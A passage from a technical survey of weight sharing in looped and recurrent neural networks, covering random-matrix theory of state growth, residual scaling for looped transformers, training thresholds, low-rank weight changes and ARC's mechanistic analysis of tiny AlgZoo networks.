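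The formula for the radius is asymptotic, so these figures are estimates. Below a width of about 165 the formula fails, because it requires the square root of a negative number. It also gives an average, and individual matrices vary. By the same theory, roughly one matrix in five at width 1,024 has a radius below 1 and will not explode.

The variation also makes the average over weights misleading, because a few matrices with unusually large eigenvalues account for most of it. For complex-valued matrices, which are easier to analyse, Bar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the mean squared growth of a random input. The bound is about 500,000 at width 1,024 and 200 steps. The expected spectral radius for these matrices, about 1.025, would give squared growth of only about 23,000, even along the top direction.

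Bar and colleagues shrink the weights slightly so that the radius falls below 1 about 86% of the time. At width 1,024, this reduces each weight by about 3.3%. At the expected radius, the state would then shrink 34-fold along the top direction over 200 repetitions, whereas with the original weights it would grow 22-fold. So a theory that gets the weights' scale wrong by a few per cent can be badly wrong about the state after 200 repetitions.

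They also trained linear recurrent networks on three tasks with sequences of up to 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000 steps. Training failed on all three with Glorot initialisation because the states exploded. It succeeded with the smaller weights, and the network reached 81.5% accuracy on images that it read one pixel at a time.

These results count against predictions based only on the distribution of the weights, but less so against an estimator that uses W itself. In a linear network, cumulant propagation updates the covariance exactly at each step, so it would reproduce the growth produced by any particular matrix, even an atypical one. A nonlinear activation function reintroduces truncation error, and nobody has proved how quickly that error grows when the same matrix repeatedly amplifies the same directions.

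### Residual connections add up the same vector

With one shared matrix, a residual network follows the rule

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + W φ(hₜ₋₁)

Yang's Theorem D.14 describes this network at infinite width. It uses two kinds of overlap, averaged over the neurons. K(s, t) is the overlap between the states at steps s and t, and C(s, t) is the overlap between the state at step s and the update Wφ(hₜ) that the network computes from the state at step t. If the weights have variance σ²/n, the mean squared state follows

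K(t, t) = K(t−1, t−1) + 2C(t−1, t−1) + σ² × average of φ(hₜ₋₁)²

C(s, t) = C(s−1, t) + σ² × average of φ(hₛ₋₁) φ(hₜ), starting from C(0, t) = 0

The C term in the first line is absent in an untied network because the next matrix is independent of the current state. In a tied network, every earlier use of W contributes to that term. With ReLU, these contributions can't be negative because ReLU's outputs are never negative. Yang says the state therefore grows much faster than in an untied residual network.

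Two steps without an activation function are enough to see this. Let σ² be 1 and let h₀ have length 1. The two networks compute

tied: h₂ = h₀ + 2Wh₀ + W²h₀

untied: h₂ = h₀ + W₁h₀ + W₂h₀ + W₂W₁h₀

In the infinite-width limit, h₀, Wh₀ and W²h₀ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the tied state, h₀ + 2Wh₀ + W²h₀, has squared length 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. The untied state is the sum of four perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its squared length is 4. The tied state is longer because its two first-order updates are the same vector, Wh₀, and doubling a vector quadruples its squared length.

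After t steps, the tied network has added C(t, m) copies of Wᵐh₀, where C(t, m) now stands for the number of ways to choose m items from t. The untied network has the same number of terms, but each is a different vector. The squared lengths are

tied: C(t, 0)² + C(t, 1)² + … + C(t, t)² = C(2t, t)

untied: C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, t) = 2ᵗ

At t = 8, these are 12,870 and 256. In the network without residual connections, tied and untied states had the same length at infinite width because correlations between steps did not affect any single step. Here the final state is a sum over all the steps, so the correlations directly affect its length, and widening the network does not remove them.

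Designers of deep networks usually control this growth by multiplying each update by a small constant c before adding it. *Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what c should be for a looped network. With c included, the tied sum becomes the sum of C(t, m)² c²ᵐ, and the untied one becomes (1 + c²)ᵗ. The squared lengths for 16 loops or 16 separate layers are as follows.

| Multiplier c | Tied | Untied |
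|---|---|---|
| 1 | 601,080,390 | 65,536 |
| 1/√16 | 223 | 2.6 |
| 1/16 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

An established rule for deep untied networks sets c to 1/√L for L layers. Under this rule, the untied network's squared length levels off at about 2.7 as the network gets deeper, but the tied network's squared length keeps growing with the number of loops. Setting c to 1/L instead keeps the tied network's squared length below 2.3 for any number of loops.

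Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in randomly initialised transformers. They repeated one 12-layer stack up to 64 times and compared it with a chain of independent stacks. Without a multiplier, the updates from successive loops pointed partly in the same direction, while those from independent stacks were nearly perpendicular to one another. Only a multiplier proportional to 1/N, for N loops, kept the size of the looped model's state stable.

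Training makes the loops match even more closely, because a change to a shared weight acts in every loop at once. Wang and colleagues prove that, for linear networks trained by plain gradient descent, 1/N is the only scaling that keeps the starting state bounded without making the effect of training vanish as N grows. They extend the result to activation functions and the usual optimiser under further assumptions. In their language-model experiments with up to 8 loops, the best learning rate for the smallest model remained best under this rule. With no multiplier, 1/√N, or a multiplier that shrank faster than 1/N, the best learning rate shifted as loops were added and the final loss was worse.

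Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Loo-P beyond Language*, also divide updates by the number of loops, reasoning that shared weights can correlate the updates. They divide by the number of distinct layers in the block as well, arguing that repeated passes tie the layers' computations together, whereas Wang and colleagues divide by the square root of that number, as if the layers were independent. Xu and colleagues' language models reached a lower loss with their own recipe than with their reproduction of Wang and colleagues' recipe. However, their recipe also gives attention and feedforward steps different weights and changes the size of the updates from loop to loop, so the comparison doesn't show which rule for layers is better.

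The residual calculation implies that formulas for untied weights give the wrong size for a looped transformer's state after only two loops, at any width. But Yang's equations supply the missing terms, so the size can still be calculated.

### Networks that repeat until they settle

A deep equilibrium network takes repetition to its limit. Its output is the state that no longer changes when the network applies its layer again. In the linear version, the network receives an input x at every step, and the output z satisfies

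z = Wz + x, so z = x + Wx + W²x + …

The series converges only if the spectral radius of W is below 1.

In *Deep equilibrium networks are sensitive to initialization statistics*, Agarwala and Schoenholz (2022) examined whether the type of random matrix used for W matters. They compared matrices with independent normal entries, random orthogonal matrices (scaled rotations and reflections) and random symmetric matrices, in which the weight from neuron i to neuron j equals the weight from j to i. Here V is the mean squared singular value of W, which for independent entries is n times their variance.

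If each step has its own matrix and the network is wide, the mean squared length of the state depends only on V and settles at 1/(1 − V) times that of the input. The same is true of tied networks with independent or orthogonal weights, but not of those with symmetric weights, because powers of a symmetric matrix overlap with one another. At V = 0.2, the ratio is 1.25 for untied networks with any of the three kinds of matrix, but about 3.1 for tied symmetric networks. Tied symmetric networks also stop converging at V = 0.25, where the spectral radius reaches 1, whereas the untied theory predicts convergence up to V = 1.

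Even with independent weights, tying changes how much the output's squared length varies between random inputs. This variation is a property of individual networks, so it matters for the average over inputs as well as the average over weights. Near V = 1, the variance grows like 1/(1 − V)² in the untied network and like 1/(1 − V)⁴ in the tied one. At V = 0.9, it is about 46 times larger in the tied network, according to Agarwala and Schoenholz's formulas for wide networks. For orthogonal weights, the exponent is 3.

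The untied theory was more accurate in simulations with an activation function. At width 1,000, it predicted the size of the settled state well for independent and orthogonal weights but again failed for symmetric ones.

The choice of matrix also affected training. Agarwala and Schoenholz trained small equilibrium transformers on Wikipedia text, ten times for each kind of starting weights. At the largest starting scale, the average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 68 for symmetric weights, 112 for orthogonal ones and 482 for independent ones. Independent weights also produced the best single run, at 56, so their high average reflects runs that failed to converge.

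A calculation for a wide untied network often needs only the scale of the weights. A tied network may require more detail about W, such as how its left and right singular vectors are related. Repetition makes estimation harder in this way, though an estimator that reads the weights has access to that detail.

### How looped language models stay stable

Developers of looped models ran into instability before most of this theory existed. Wang and colleagues report that the states in Huginn's first large training run collapsed, and its developers succeeded only after changing the normalisation and cutting the learning rate tenfold. Ouro's developers reduced the number of loops after seeing sudden jumps in the loss. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, describes released models with four loops.

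Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced much of the problem to a single matrix. They write one loop as

hₜ₊₁ = A hₜ + B e + R(hₜ, e)

where e is the input that the model receives again at each loop, A controls how much of the old state carries over, and R contains all the attention and feedforward steps. If R is left out, the state stays bounded when the spectral radius of A is below 1. Suppose A simply multiplies the state by 0.5. The state then settles at twice Be, and the influence of any earlier state halves with each loop, falling below 0.1% after ten. With a factor of 1, the state grows by Be at every loop and never settles. Adding the input directly to the state puts A at exactly this borderline. Huginn's method of joining the two and multiplying by a learned matrix leaves A unconstrained.

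In Prairie and colleagues' tests, training diverged in exactly the runs that learned a spectral radius of at least 1. The large radius could have been a symptom of divergence rather than its cause, so they constrained A to be a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. A 140-million-parameter model that had previously diverged then trained normally. The constrained design also converged at a learning rate of 0.001, while the original diverged at anything above 0.0002. Normalising the state within the loop helped less, raising the limit to 0.0004. At larger scales the loss still jumped late in training until they normalised e.

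The constraint applies only to A. It works by making the model forget old states, which limits how many repetitions can build on one another. Other designs instead restrict how much each repetition changes the state. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) combines a learned scale on each layer's output with a gate biased towards leaving the state unchanged, and GLM-5.4's gate has a similar purpose.

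Ouro needs the normalisation between its loops to predict accurately, but not to keep its state from exploding. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) removed this normalisation from the released models without retraining them, leaving the normalisation inside the block and before the output in place. On a task with two possible answers, the larger Ouro's accuracy at four loops fell from 64% to zero, which means its top prediction was no longer either of the two answers. Yet the size of the state never rose above about twice its value after one loop.

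They then trained small models from scratch with and without the normalisation, 16 of each, on two artificial tasks. The models without it did at least as well at the four loops used in training and better at higher loop counts. Ouro probably failed because a trained model relies on receiving the kind of state it received during training, and the change altered that state. The growth that random matrix theory predicts did not cause Ouro's failure. The small models had only 19 million parameters, though, and larger ones might still need the normalisation to train successfully.

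### Real loop counts and real widths

In a linear network of width n without residual connections, problems start at around √n steps. Most looped language models that companies have released run far fewer. Research models go somewhat further. For example, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained language models that apply four layers up to 12 times. The last column below gives the width whose square root equals the loop count. A much wider network is well within the safe range.

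| Model | Loops | Width with √n equal to the loop count |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 3 | 9 |
| Ouro | 4 | 16 |
| Parcae | 8 | 64 |
| Four-layer research models | up to 12 | 144 |
| Huginn | 32 on average | 1,024 |
| Four models in Blayney and colleagues' long runs | 128 | 16,384 |

Language models with a billion or more parameters usually have widths of at least 2,000, and the square root of 2,000 is about 45. Two to eight loops are far below this, and Huginn's 32 are of the same order. If such models behaved like random linear networks, 128 loops would be too many for most of them. Liu's Sudoku model runs for 20,000 steps, which exceeds even its width, because a model with 7 million parameters can't contain a square matrix wider than about 2,600.

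These long runs are also the best evidence that the threshold doesn't carry over directly to these models. Liu's model kept improving, and Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settled down in Blayney and colleagues' runs. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, also reports path independence, meaning that the model reaches much the same end state from different starting states, which would not happen if small differences between states grew from loop to loop.

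Residual connections are one reason. If each update is multiplied by 1/N, a direction with eigenvalue λ grows by a factor of (1 + λ/N)ᴺ over N loops, which is close to e^λ. Raising λ from 1 to 1.016 then increases the total growth by about 1.6%, whether the network runs for 32 loops or 3,000, so the √n threshold disappears. Adding the same vector repeatedly still causes faster growth, but the multiplier keeps it bounded.

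Normalisation is less helpful because it fixes the length of the state but not its direction. Repeatedly multiplying by W and rescaling is a standard way to find a matrix's top eigenvector, because the state turns towards the directions with the largest eigenvalues wherever it starts. A normalised linear network could therefore look stable while losing all information about its input. Supplying the input again at each loop counteracts this, which may be part of why so many designs do it.

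Whether the state explodes also depends on the activation function. A function such as tanh caps each neuron's output, so the state stays bounded even if the spectral radius of W is well above 1. ReLU has no cap, and scaling its input by ten scales its output by ten, so without normalisation a ReLU network can explode much as a linear one does. In Segadlo and colleagues' simulations at width 1,000, recurrent networks departed from the wide-network theory within 30 steps, which suggests that √n is still a reasonable guide to when that theory becomes unreliable for simple random networks.

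Bar and colleagues' threshold describes W before training, when its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 only by chance. Gradient descent can move that eigenvalue much further in either direction. In Prairie and colleagues' diverging runs, the spectral radius rose during training, which no calculation from the initial weight distribution would have predicted. The practical approach for a trained model is to measure how its loop stretches and shrinks the states it visits.

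## Whether training keeps the layers close to independent

The infinite-width theorems compare tied and untied networks before training, or after training that hardly changes their internal states. Training usually changes useful networks more than that. In Bauer and colleagues' model of such training, tied and untied networks have the same internal states up to a certain strength of training and clearly different ones beyond it. Other researchers found that the trained weight matrix in their networks is still mostly its initial random matrix, plus a small learned part that works only with that particular random matrix.

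### Training as a draw from a distribution

Bauer and colleagues add random noise to every step of gradient descent, along with weight decay, which pulls each weight gently towards zero. The weights then never stop moving, but after long enough the probability of finding them at any particular setting Θ stops changing. It is

P(Θ) ∝ P₀(Θ) × exp(−E(Θ) / 2K)

where E is the total squared error on the training data and K is the strength of the noise. P₀ is the distribution the weights would have with no data at all, in which they are independent normal numbers. A trained network is therefore a random network drawn with a preference for fitting the data, so the methods for random networks can be extended to it.

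The readout weights have variance v/n² instead of the more common v/n, which makes them about 45 times smaller at width 2,048. An untrained network's output is therefore close to zero, and tiny adjustments spread over all the weights can't bring it to the target. The states have to change until they line up with the readout. Researchers call this feature learning, and the tangent-kernel results leave it out.

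In a very wide network, the theory depends on the weights only through the kernel. After training, as before, the tied and untied networks differ only by a mask that sets the overlaps between different steps to zero in the untied network's equations. However, the kernel that the mask acts on now depends on the task.

### A threshold in the strength of training

Suppose that input arrives only at the first step and that the error depends only on the last. The strength of the learning signal is then

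λ = y² / (u v w^(T−2))

where y is the target, T is the step at which the output appears, and u, w and v set the variances of the input, recurrent and readout weights. A large target or small starting weights make λ large.

Bauer and colleagues solved the case T = 4 exactly for a linear network that fits a single training example. The network computes h₁ = Ux, h₂ = Wh₁ and h₃ = Wh₂, and reads its output from h₃. For weak signals, their equations imply that each of these three multiplications enlarges the mean squared state by the same factor r relative to random weights, where λ = r³(r − 1).

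| λ | Extra growth per step (r) | Mean squared h₃ compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |

Up to λ = 8, tied and untied networks both follow this table, and their states at different steps do not overlap. Above λ = 8, the tied network's states begin to point partly in the same direction, and just above this threshold the overlap grows with the square root of λ − 8. The untied network's states do not overlap at any signal strength.

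Random weights rarely produce a large final state, so a network needs unusual weights to reach a large target. An untied network needs them separately in every layer. In a tied network whose states line up, one change to W that amplifies their common direction helps at every step. But few weight matrices line the states up, so the benefit outweighs this rarity only when the required amplification is large. In this small case, that happens once each step would otherwise have to more than double the mean squared state.

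States that reverse direction at every step would fit the target equally well. Bauer and colleagues prevented this by letting each state keep a little of the previous one at first, then gradually removing this memory during training.

### How well the theory fits simulations

Bauer and colleagues trained networks of width 2,048 with noisy gradient descent and measured the overlap between steps. In the four-step case, the overlap closely followed the predicted curve on both sides of the threshold. The theory has no formula for this curve in longer networks, but numerical solutions of its equations show a transition in those networks too.

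They also trained eight-step linear networks to sort four unrelated inputs into two classes. The tied and untied kernels matched when the signal was weak. With a strong signal, the tied network's states overlapped across steps and one eigenvalue of W moved well away from the others, while nothing similar happened in the untied network. Yet the last state grouped the inputs by class in both networks, and their predictions were similar, so the outputs alone would have given little reason to suspect that the internal states differed.

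Repeating the classification task with a smooth, odd activation function also produced the transition. In a separate test, a nonlinear recurrent network learned to produce one cycle of a cosine over ten steps, and its kernel came closer to the prediction as the network got wider.

Below the threshold, a calculation for a trained network can treat the steps as independent, leaving out the overlaps between them, and still get the kernel right, provided it includes the effect of training. At λ = 8, a formula for fresh random weights would underestimate the mean squared final state by a factor of eight, with or without weight sharing. Above the threshold, the calculation must also include the overlaps if the network is tied, but not if it is untied.

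### Targets at several steps

Weight sharing also affects the outputs when the network has a target at more than one step. Bauer and colleagues gave a linear network one two-dimensional input and asked it to output a sine wave, one value per step. A single rotation matrix, applied repeatedly, solves this task. During training, they supplied the target at only some of the steps.

The tied network filled in the missing values after seeing a few targets, and W acquired the pair of complex eigenvalues of the correct rotation. The untied network's outputs fell back towards zero at every step without a target. It could have represented the same solution by using the same rotation in every layer, but nothing in its training favoured that.

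The mask explains the difference. If the targets link step 1 to step 2 and step 2 to step 3, the tied network's equations contain a term that links step 1 to step 3 through step 2. The mask removes this term from the untied network's equations. A method that dropped the overlaps between steps would therefore predict outputs near zero at the unlabelled steps, where the real recurrent network has learned the wave. The effect is small for weak targets because the term grows with the fourth power of the target's size.

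### A random matrix plus a small learned part

The theory averages over the weights, so it does not directly describe the matrix that training produces. Neuroscientists who model the brain with recurrent networks have studied this matrix for years. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) analysed networks whose weights are the sum of a random matrix and a low-rank matrix. A rank-one matrix has the form mnᵀ. Its output is the vector m scaled by the input's overlap with the vector n, so it responds to one direction and writes to one direction. The paper proposed, as a working hypothesis for reverse-engineering trained networks, that low-rank structure determines what a recurrent network computes.

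Ordinary training can produce such a structure without any constraint that favours it. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained networks of 256 neurons on three tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the sign of the latest pulse in each of two channels. They wrote the final weights as

W = W₀ + ΔW

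where W₀ is the random starting matrix and ΔW is everything that training changed. They then replaced ΔW with its best approximation of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on, while keeping W₀. A rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the loss below 5% of its initial value.

A larger example, an LSTM trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, gave a similar result. Keeping the initial weights W₀ and a rank-10 approximation of each change made by training preserved the final accuracy. When Schuessler and colleagues truncated the complete trained matrices instead, they needed more than half of the full rank of 256 to get close to that accuracy.

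Pellegrino and Cayco-Gajic (2023), in *Low Tensor Rank Learning of Neural Dynamics*, found that the weights stayed within one fixed low-dimensional subspace throughout training, both in a network trained on a motor task and in networks fitted to neural recordings from animals learning the task. They also proved limits on the rank of the weight changes that gradient descent makes in such tasks.

Bauer and colleagues' four-step example suggests where the two parts come from. The training data constrain W only through the states, so once the states are known, all we know about W is that it maps h₁ to h₂ and h₂ to h₃. Gaussian conditioning, the argument that showed why reuse does little harm in a wide random network, then gives

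W = h₂h₁ᵀ/|h₁|² + h₃h₂ᵀ/|h₂|² + R

when h₁ and h₂ are perpendicular. The first two terms have rank one, and R is a random matrix that sends h₁ and h₂ to zero. For a single training example, the weights are thus a rank-two matrix plus a random one.

### The learned part depends on the random part

An analyst generally can't discard the random part or replace it with a statistical summary, because the trained network depends on its specific entries. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀ and left ΔW alone, the distribution of entries stayed exactly the same, but performance deteriorated badly on all three tasks unless the starting weights had been very weak.

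A linear version of their network explains why. It receives a constant input through a vector m, and a vector w reads out the state after it settles. Signals pass through W₀ again and again on the way, which multiplies them by

B = (I − W₀)⁻¹ = I + W₀ + W₀² + …

Computing the gradient sends the error back through the same loops, so training's first change is proportional to BᵀwmᵀBᵀ. This has rank one, but its two directions depend on all the entries of W₀. The change fits W₀ closely enough that W₀ amplifies its effect, so a smaller change is enough.

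If the entries of W₀ have variance g²/n, their leading-order formula predicts that shuffling brings the loss back to g⁴(2 − g²)² times its initial value, which is 35% at g = 0.6 and 93% at g = 0.9. Simulations showed the same trend but matched the formula only roughly, especially for large targets.

This dependence is a problem for any estimate that keeps the learned part and treats the rest of W as a fresh random draw. The network still has a short description, however. At width 256, a rank-10 change takes 5,120 numbers, compared with 65,536 for the whole matrix, and the random number generator's seed recreates W₀ exactly. ARC's programme, which looks for short explanations that help an estimator, could perhaps use such a description, but the estimator would still have to account for how the learned directions interact with that particular W₀.

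### Looking for learning among the eigenvalues

A common way to find what a network has learned is to compare its weights with a random matrix and examine where they differ. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied this to trained deep networks using singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Most singular values had the statistics of a random matrix, and only the directions belonging to the largest ones differed from what a random matrix would give.

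For a recurrent network, eigenvalues are the more natural choice because the network applies the same matrix repeatedly. The eigenvalues of a wide W₀ fill a disc of radius g, called the bulk. If an eigenvalue of the trained matrix lies further outside this disc than chance would explain, it is an outlier and probably reflects learning.

Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, give the best evidence that outliers matter. They trained networks of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the activity of eight arm muscles in a macaque making 27 different reaching movements. A parameter γ controlled how far training had to restructure the recurrent weights. As γ increased, eigenvalues left the bulk, many of them in complex pairs that make the activity oscillate. Removing an outlier often damaged performance substantially, while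 removing a bulk eigenvalue had almost no effect.

That result is compatible with the shuffling experiment, in which the random part was essential, because Clark and colleagues removed only one eigenvalue at a time. Each removal left the other thousand or so in place and preserved nearly all of their relationship to the learned part, which shuffling destroys.

The absence of outliers is much weaker evidence. As γ approached zero, Clark and colleagues' networks still reproduced the muscle activity accurately, although training had left the recurrent weights unstructured and effectively adjusted only the readout. Training did change the recurrent weights in Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), who trained linear recurrent networks to accumulate a noisy input over time and tracked the learning through a single eigenvalue. When training changes the network only slightly from a strong random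 start, the eigenvalue that the task needs lies inside the bulk, where a search for outliers would miss it.

Training can also move eigenvalues inwards. *full-FORCE* (2017) trained a network of 300 neurons to produce oscillations, starting from an eigenvalue bulk of radius 1.5. Training adjusted all the recurrent weights and pulled eigenvalues with real parts above 1 back towards zero, which made the network more stable. A test that flags only eigenvalues outside the original disc would miss this change.

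The four-step example is a cleaner case of hidden learning. Below the threshold, the rank-two part sends h₁ to h₂, h₂ to h₃ and h₃ to zero. Applying it three times gives zero, so all its eigenvalues are zero, and adding the random part creates no outlier eigenvalue in a wide network. The singular values don't reveal the learning either, because with w = 1, one separates from the random ones only if W more than doubles the mean squared size of a state, and the threshold lies exactly at that doubling. Just below λ = 8, training has made the mean squared final state almost eight times larger, yet neither the eigenvalues nor the singular values of W look unusual. Once the states align, W keeps amplifying nearly the same direction, and that direction becomes an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue.

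Counting outliers does not give the rank of the learned part either. Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, worked out the eigenvalues of a random matrix J plus a rank-one matrix mnᵀ. Every outlier λ (here an eigenvalue, not the signal strength) satisfies

λ = θ₀ + θ₁/λ + θ₂/λ² + …, where θₖ = nᵀJᵏm

If mnᵀ is independent of J, all the terms after θ₀ vanish in a wide network and there is at most one outlier, but there can be several if the two are correlated. For example, with θ₀ = 0, θ₁ = 1.44 and the rest zero, the equation becomes λ² = 1.44, so the matrix has outliers at 1.2 and −1.2, even though mnᵀ alone has no eigenvalue other than zero.

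A tiny change to the weights can also create an outlier. By their formula, the smallest rank-one change that creates an outlier at λ has size √(λ² − g²), measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an outlier at 1.2 in a random matrix with g = 0.9 and width 1,000, this is 0.79, compared with about 28 for the random matrix. Statistics of the individual weights would barely change. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that training changed the standard deviation of the recurrent weights by less than 0.5% and their mean by less than 6%. It also found that networks that had learned the same task could have quite different eigenvalues.

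A developer can compare the trained weights W with the actual starting weights W₀, which are a better baseline than a generic random matrix. Subtracting W₀ reveals changes inside the bulk as well as outside it, and Schuessler and colleagues' results suggest that the difference will often be simple. An outside evaluator who receives only W cannot make this comparison. For a looped model converted from an ordinary language model, the useful baseline is the pretrained weights from before the conversion, which were never close to random.

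### Whether strongly trained networks are easier to describe

Strong training invalidates the independent-step calculation, but it may also make the network simpler. Clark and colleagues also trained networks to produce one period of a sine wave with no input. Before training, such a network is chaotic when g is above 1, and its activity spreads over many dimensions. After training at large γ, the activity was a regular oscillation confined to almost two dimensions, and it continued past the end of the training period. An analyst could describe such a network fairly completely with a few fixed directions and the pair of outlier eigenvalues that drives the oscillation.

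However, the number of dimensions first rose with γ before falling. It rose because networks with moderate restructuring combined the learned oscillation with the original chaos. These intermediate networks are probably the hardest to summarise, and they may also be the most realistic models of the brain. In the reaching task, the networks that best matched recordings from macaque motor cortex mostly had γ around 0.1.

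A network can also change regime during a single training run. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed a random network that feeds its output back into itself while it slowly learns its readout weights. This feedback amounts to a rank-one addition to W that grows during training. At g = 1.3, the network's activity changes from chaotic to stable once the suitably scaled output reaches 0.2. The learning rate affects when this happens but not the threshold. An analysis validated early in training might therefore fail later in the same run, even if the architecture and task stay the same.

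### How far this reaches

Bauer and colleagues' exact results are for linear networks with a handful of unrelated inputs. The number of steps and examples stays fixed as the width grows, and training runs until the distribution of weights stops changing, with simpler noise than in ordinary training. The theory does not cover attention. Most of the work on low-rank changes also uses small tasks with few inputs and outputs, which is partly why the changes have low rank. A language model has to learn far more, so its ΔW may well be more complicated.

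The sharp threshold depends on states at different steps having no overlap before training, which is not true of many looped transformers. Residual connections, repeated input and ReLU-like activation functions correlate their states from the start, so training would presumably strengthen an existing alignment gradually. Looped models that settle into a cycle end up with nearly the same states on every loop, so treating those loops as independent would give badly wrong results, even if no transition like Bauer and colleagues' had occurred.

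A direct test on a looped language model would be to train matched tied and untied versions from the same random start, save the weights at intervals, and measure the overlap between loops and the rank of ΔW. Changing the scale of the starting weights would change the strength of the learning signal. If the two versions' kernels stayed similar until the signal reached some level and then diverged, some of what the small linear model shows about weight sharing would hold more generally.

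## How far small trained recurrent networks have been explained

ARC has also tried to explain individual trained networks, starting with very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a public collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has put a lot of work into a recurrent network with 432 parameters, but still can't predict its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it.

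### The task and the test of understanding

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 7, 5, the correct answer is the third position. The network reads one number at each step and updates its state by the rule

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + U xₜ), starting from h₀ = 0

After the last number, a readout matrix V turns the state into one score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. With n neurons and a list of T numbers, the network has n² + n + Tn weights.

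| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% |

Accuracy here is an average over input lists whose numbers are each drawn from a standard normal distribution. ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs, and judges the estimate in two ways.

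One way to judge a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare it with sampling, as in the matching sampling principle. A single run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs, or about 3 million multiplications, typically give its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that uses the same number of multiplications should be at least that close.

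The other is surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. A yes-or-no check that arbitrary weights would pass half the time adds one bit, and a check they would pass one time in 2,048 adds 11. Any surprise left in the network's accuracy after all the checks adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. That number can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights. For the network that chooses among ten positions, an accuracy of 10% is a legitimate mechanistic estimate that requires no checks, but it leaves the true accuracy of 95.3% unexplained.

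### Ten parameters

ARC's analysis of the smallest network led it to a version built by hand that never makes a mistake. Its weights are

U = (1, −1), W = rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), V = rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Suppose the list is 3, 1. The first step gives the state (3, 0). At the second step, the first neuron receives −3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU sets to zero, and the second neuron receives 3 − 1 = 2. The final state is (0, 2), the scores are −2 and 2, and the network correctly chooses the second position. In general, the final state is (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)), so the active neuron shows which number is larger.

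The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. ARC rescaled its neurons so that U became (1, −1), which doesn't affect the output. The two negative entries of W then lie between −1 and 0, and the two positive ones are at least 1.

Because ReLU only switches neurons on or off, the network is linear as long as the same neurons stay on. At the first step, the sign of x₀ determines which neuron is on. At the second step, the first neuron, the second or both can be on. This makes six cases, and in each of them the second score minus the first has the form

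Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with a₀ and a₁ positive. Each case covers a wedge in the plane of possible inputs. In the four wedges where a single neuron is on at the end, the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. The network's answer changes along the line a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead, so it is wrong in the sliver between the two lines.

ARC found that a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the sliver in each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian wide. A pair of normally distributed inputs is equally likely to point in any direction. The error rate is therefore the two slivers' share of the full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

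The surprise accounting is as follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four simple wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ nearly agree in the other two | 22 |

(The third row follows from the first two, so a stricter count would give about 36 bits instead of 40.) ARC thinks training plausibly needed about this much optimisation to make the coefficients nearly equal, so it is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood.

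### Why the same method stops working

For the network with four neurons and three numbers, ARC no longer regarded checking every linear piece as an adequate explanation. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle the pieces in groups, and produced two estimates that need different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less certain that these estimates amount to full understanding, but the analysis let it build a version of the network by hand with 99.99% accuracy.

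The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the smallest network, the second step turns two pieces into six. If every later step also tripled the number, a two-neuron network reading ten numbers would have 39,366 pieces. Its 26 weights take up only 832 bits at 32 bits each, so an explanation that used even one bit per piece would be far too long.

Weight sharing makes this worse in one respect, because extra steps add pieces but add new weights only in the readout. An untied network could have just as many pieces, but it would also have more weights, so ARC's standard might allow a longer explanation.

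### A running maximum in the largest network

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable job. Neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other neurons. After rescaling, their weights are close to whole numbers, and they follow the rules

neuron 2 ← ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

neuron 4 ← ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

where x is the new input. Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. With the inputs 0.5, −1.2, 1.3 and 0.9, they take these values.

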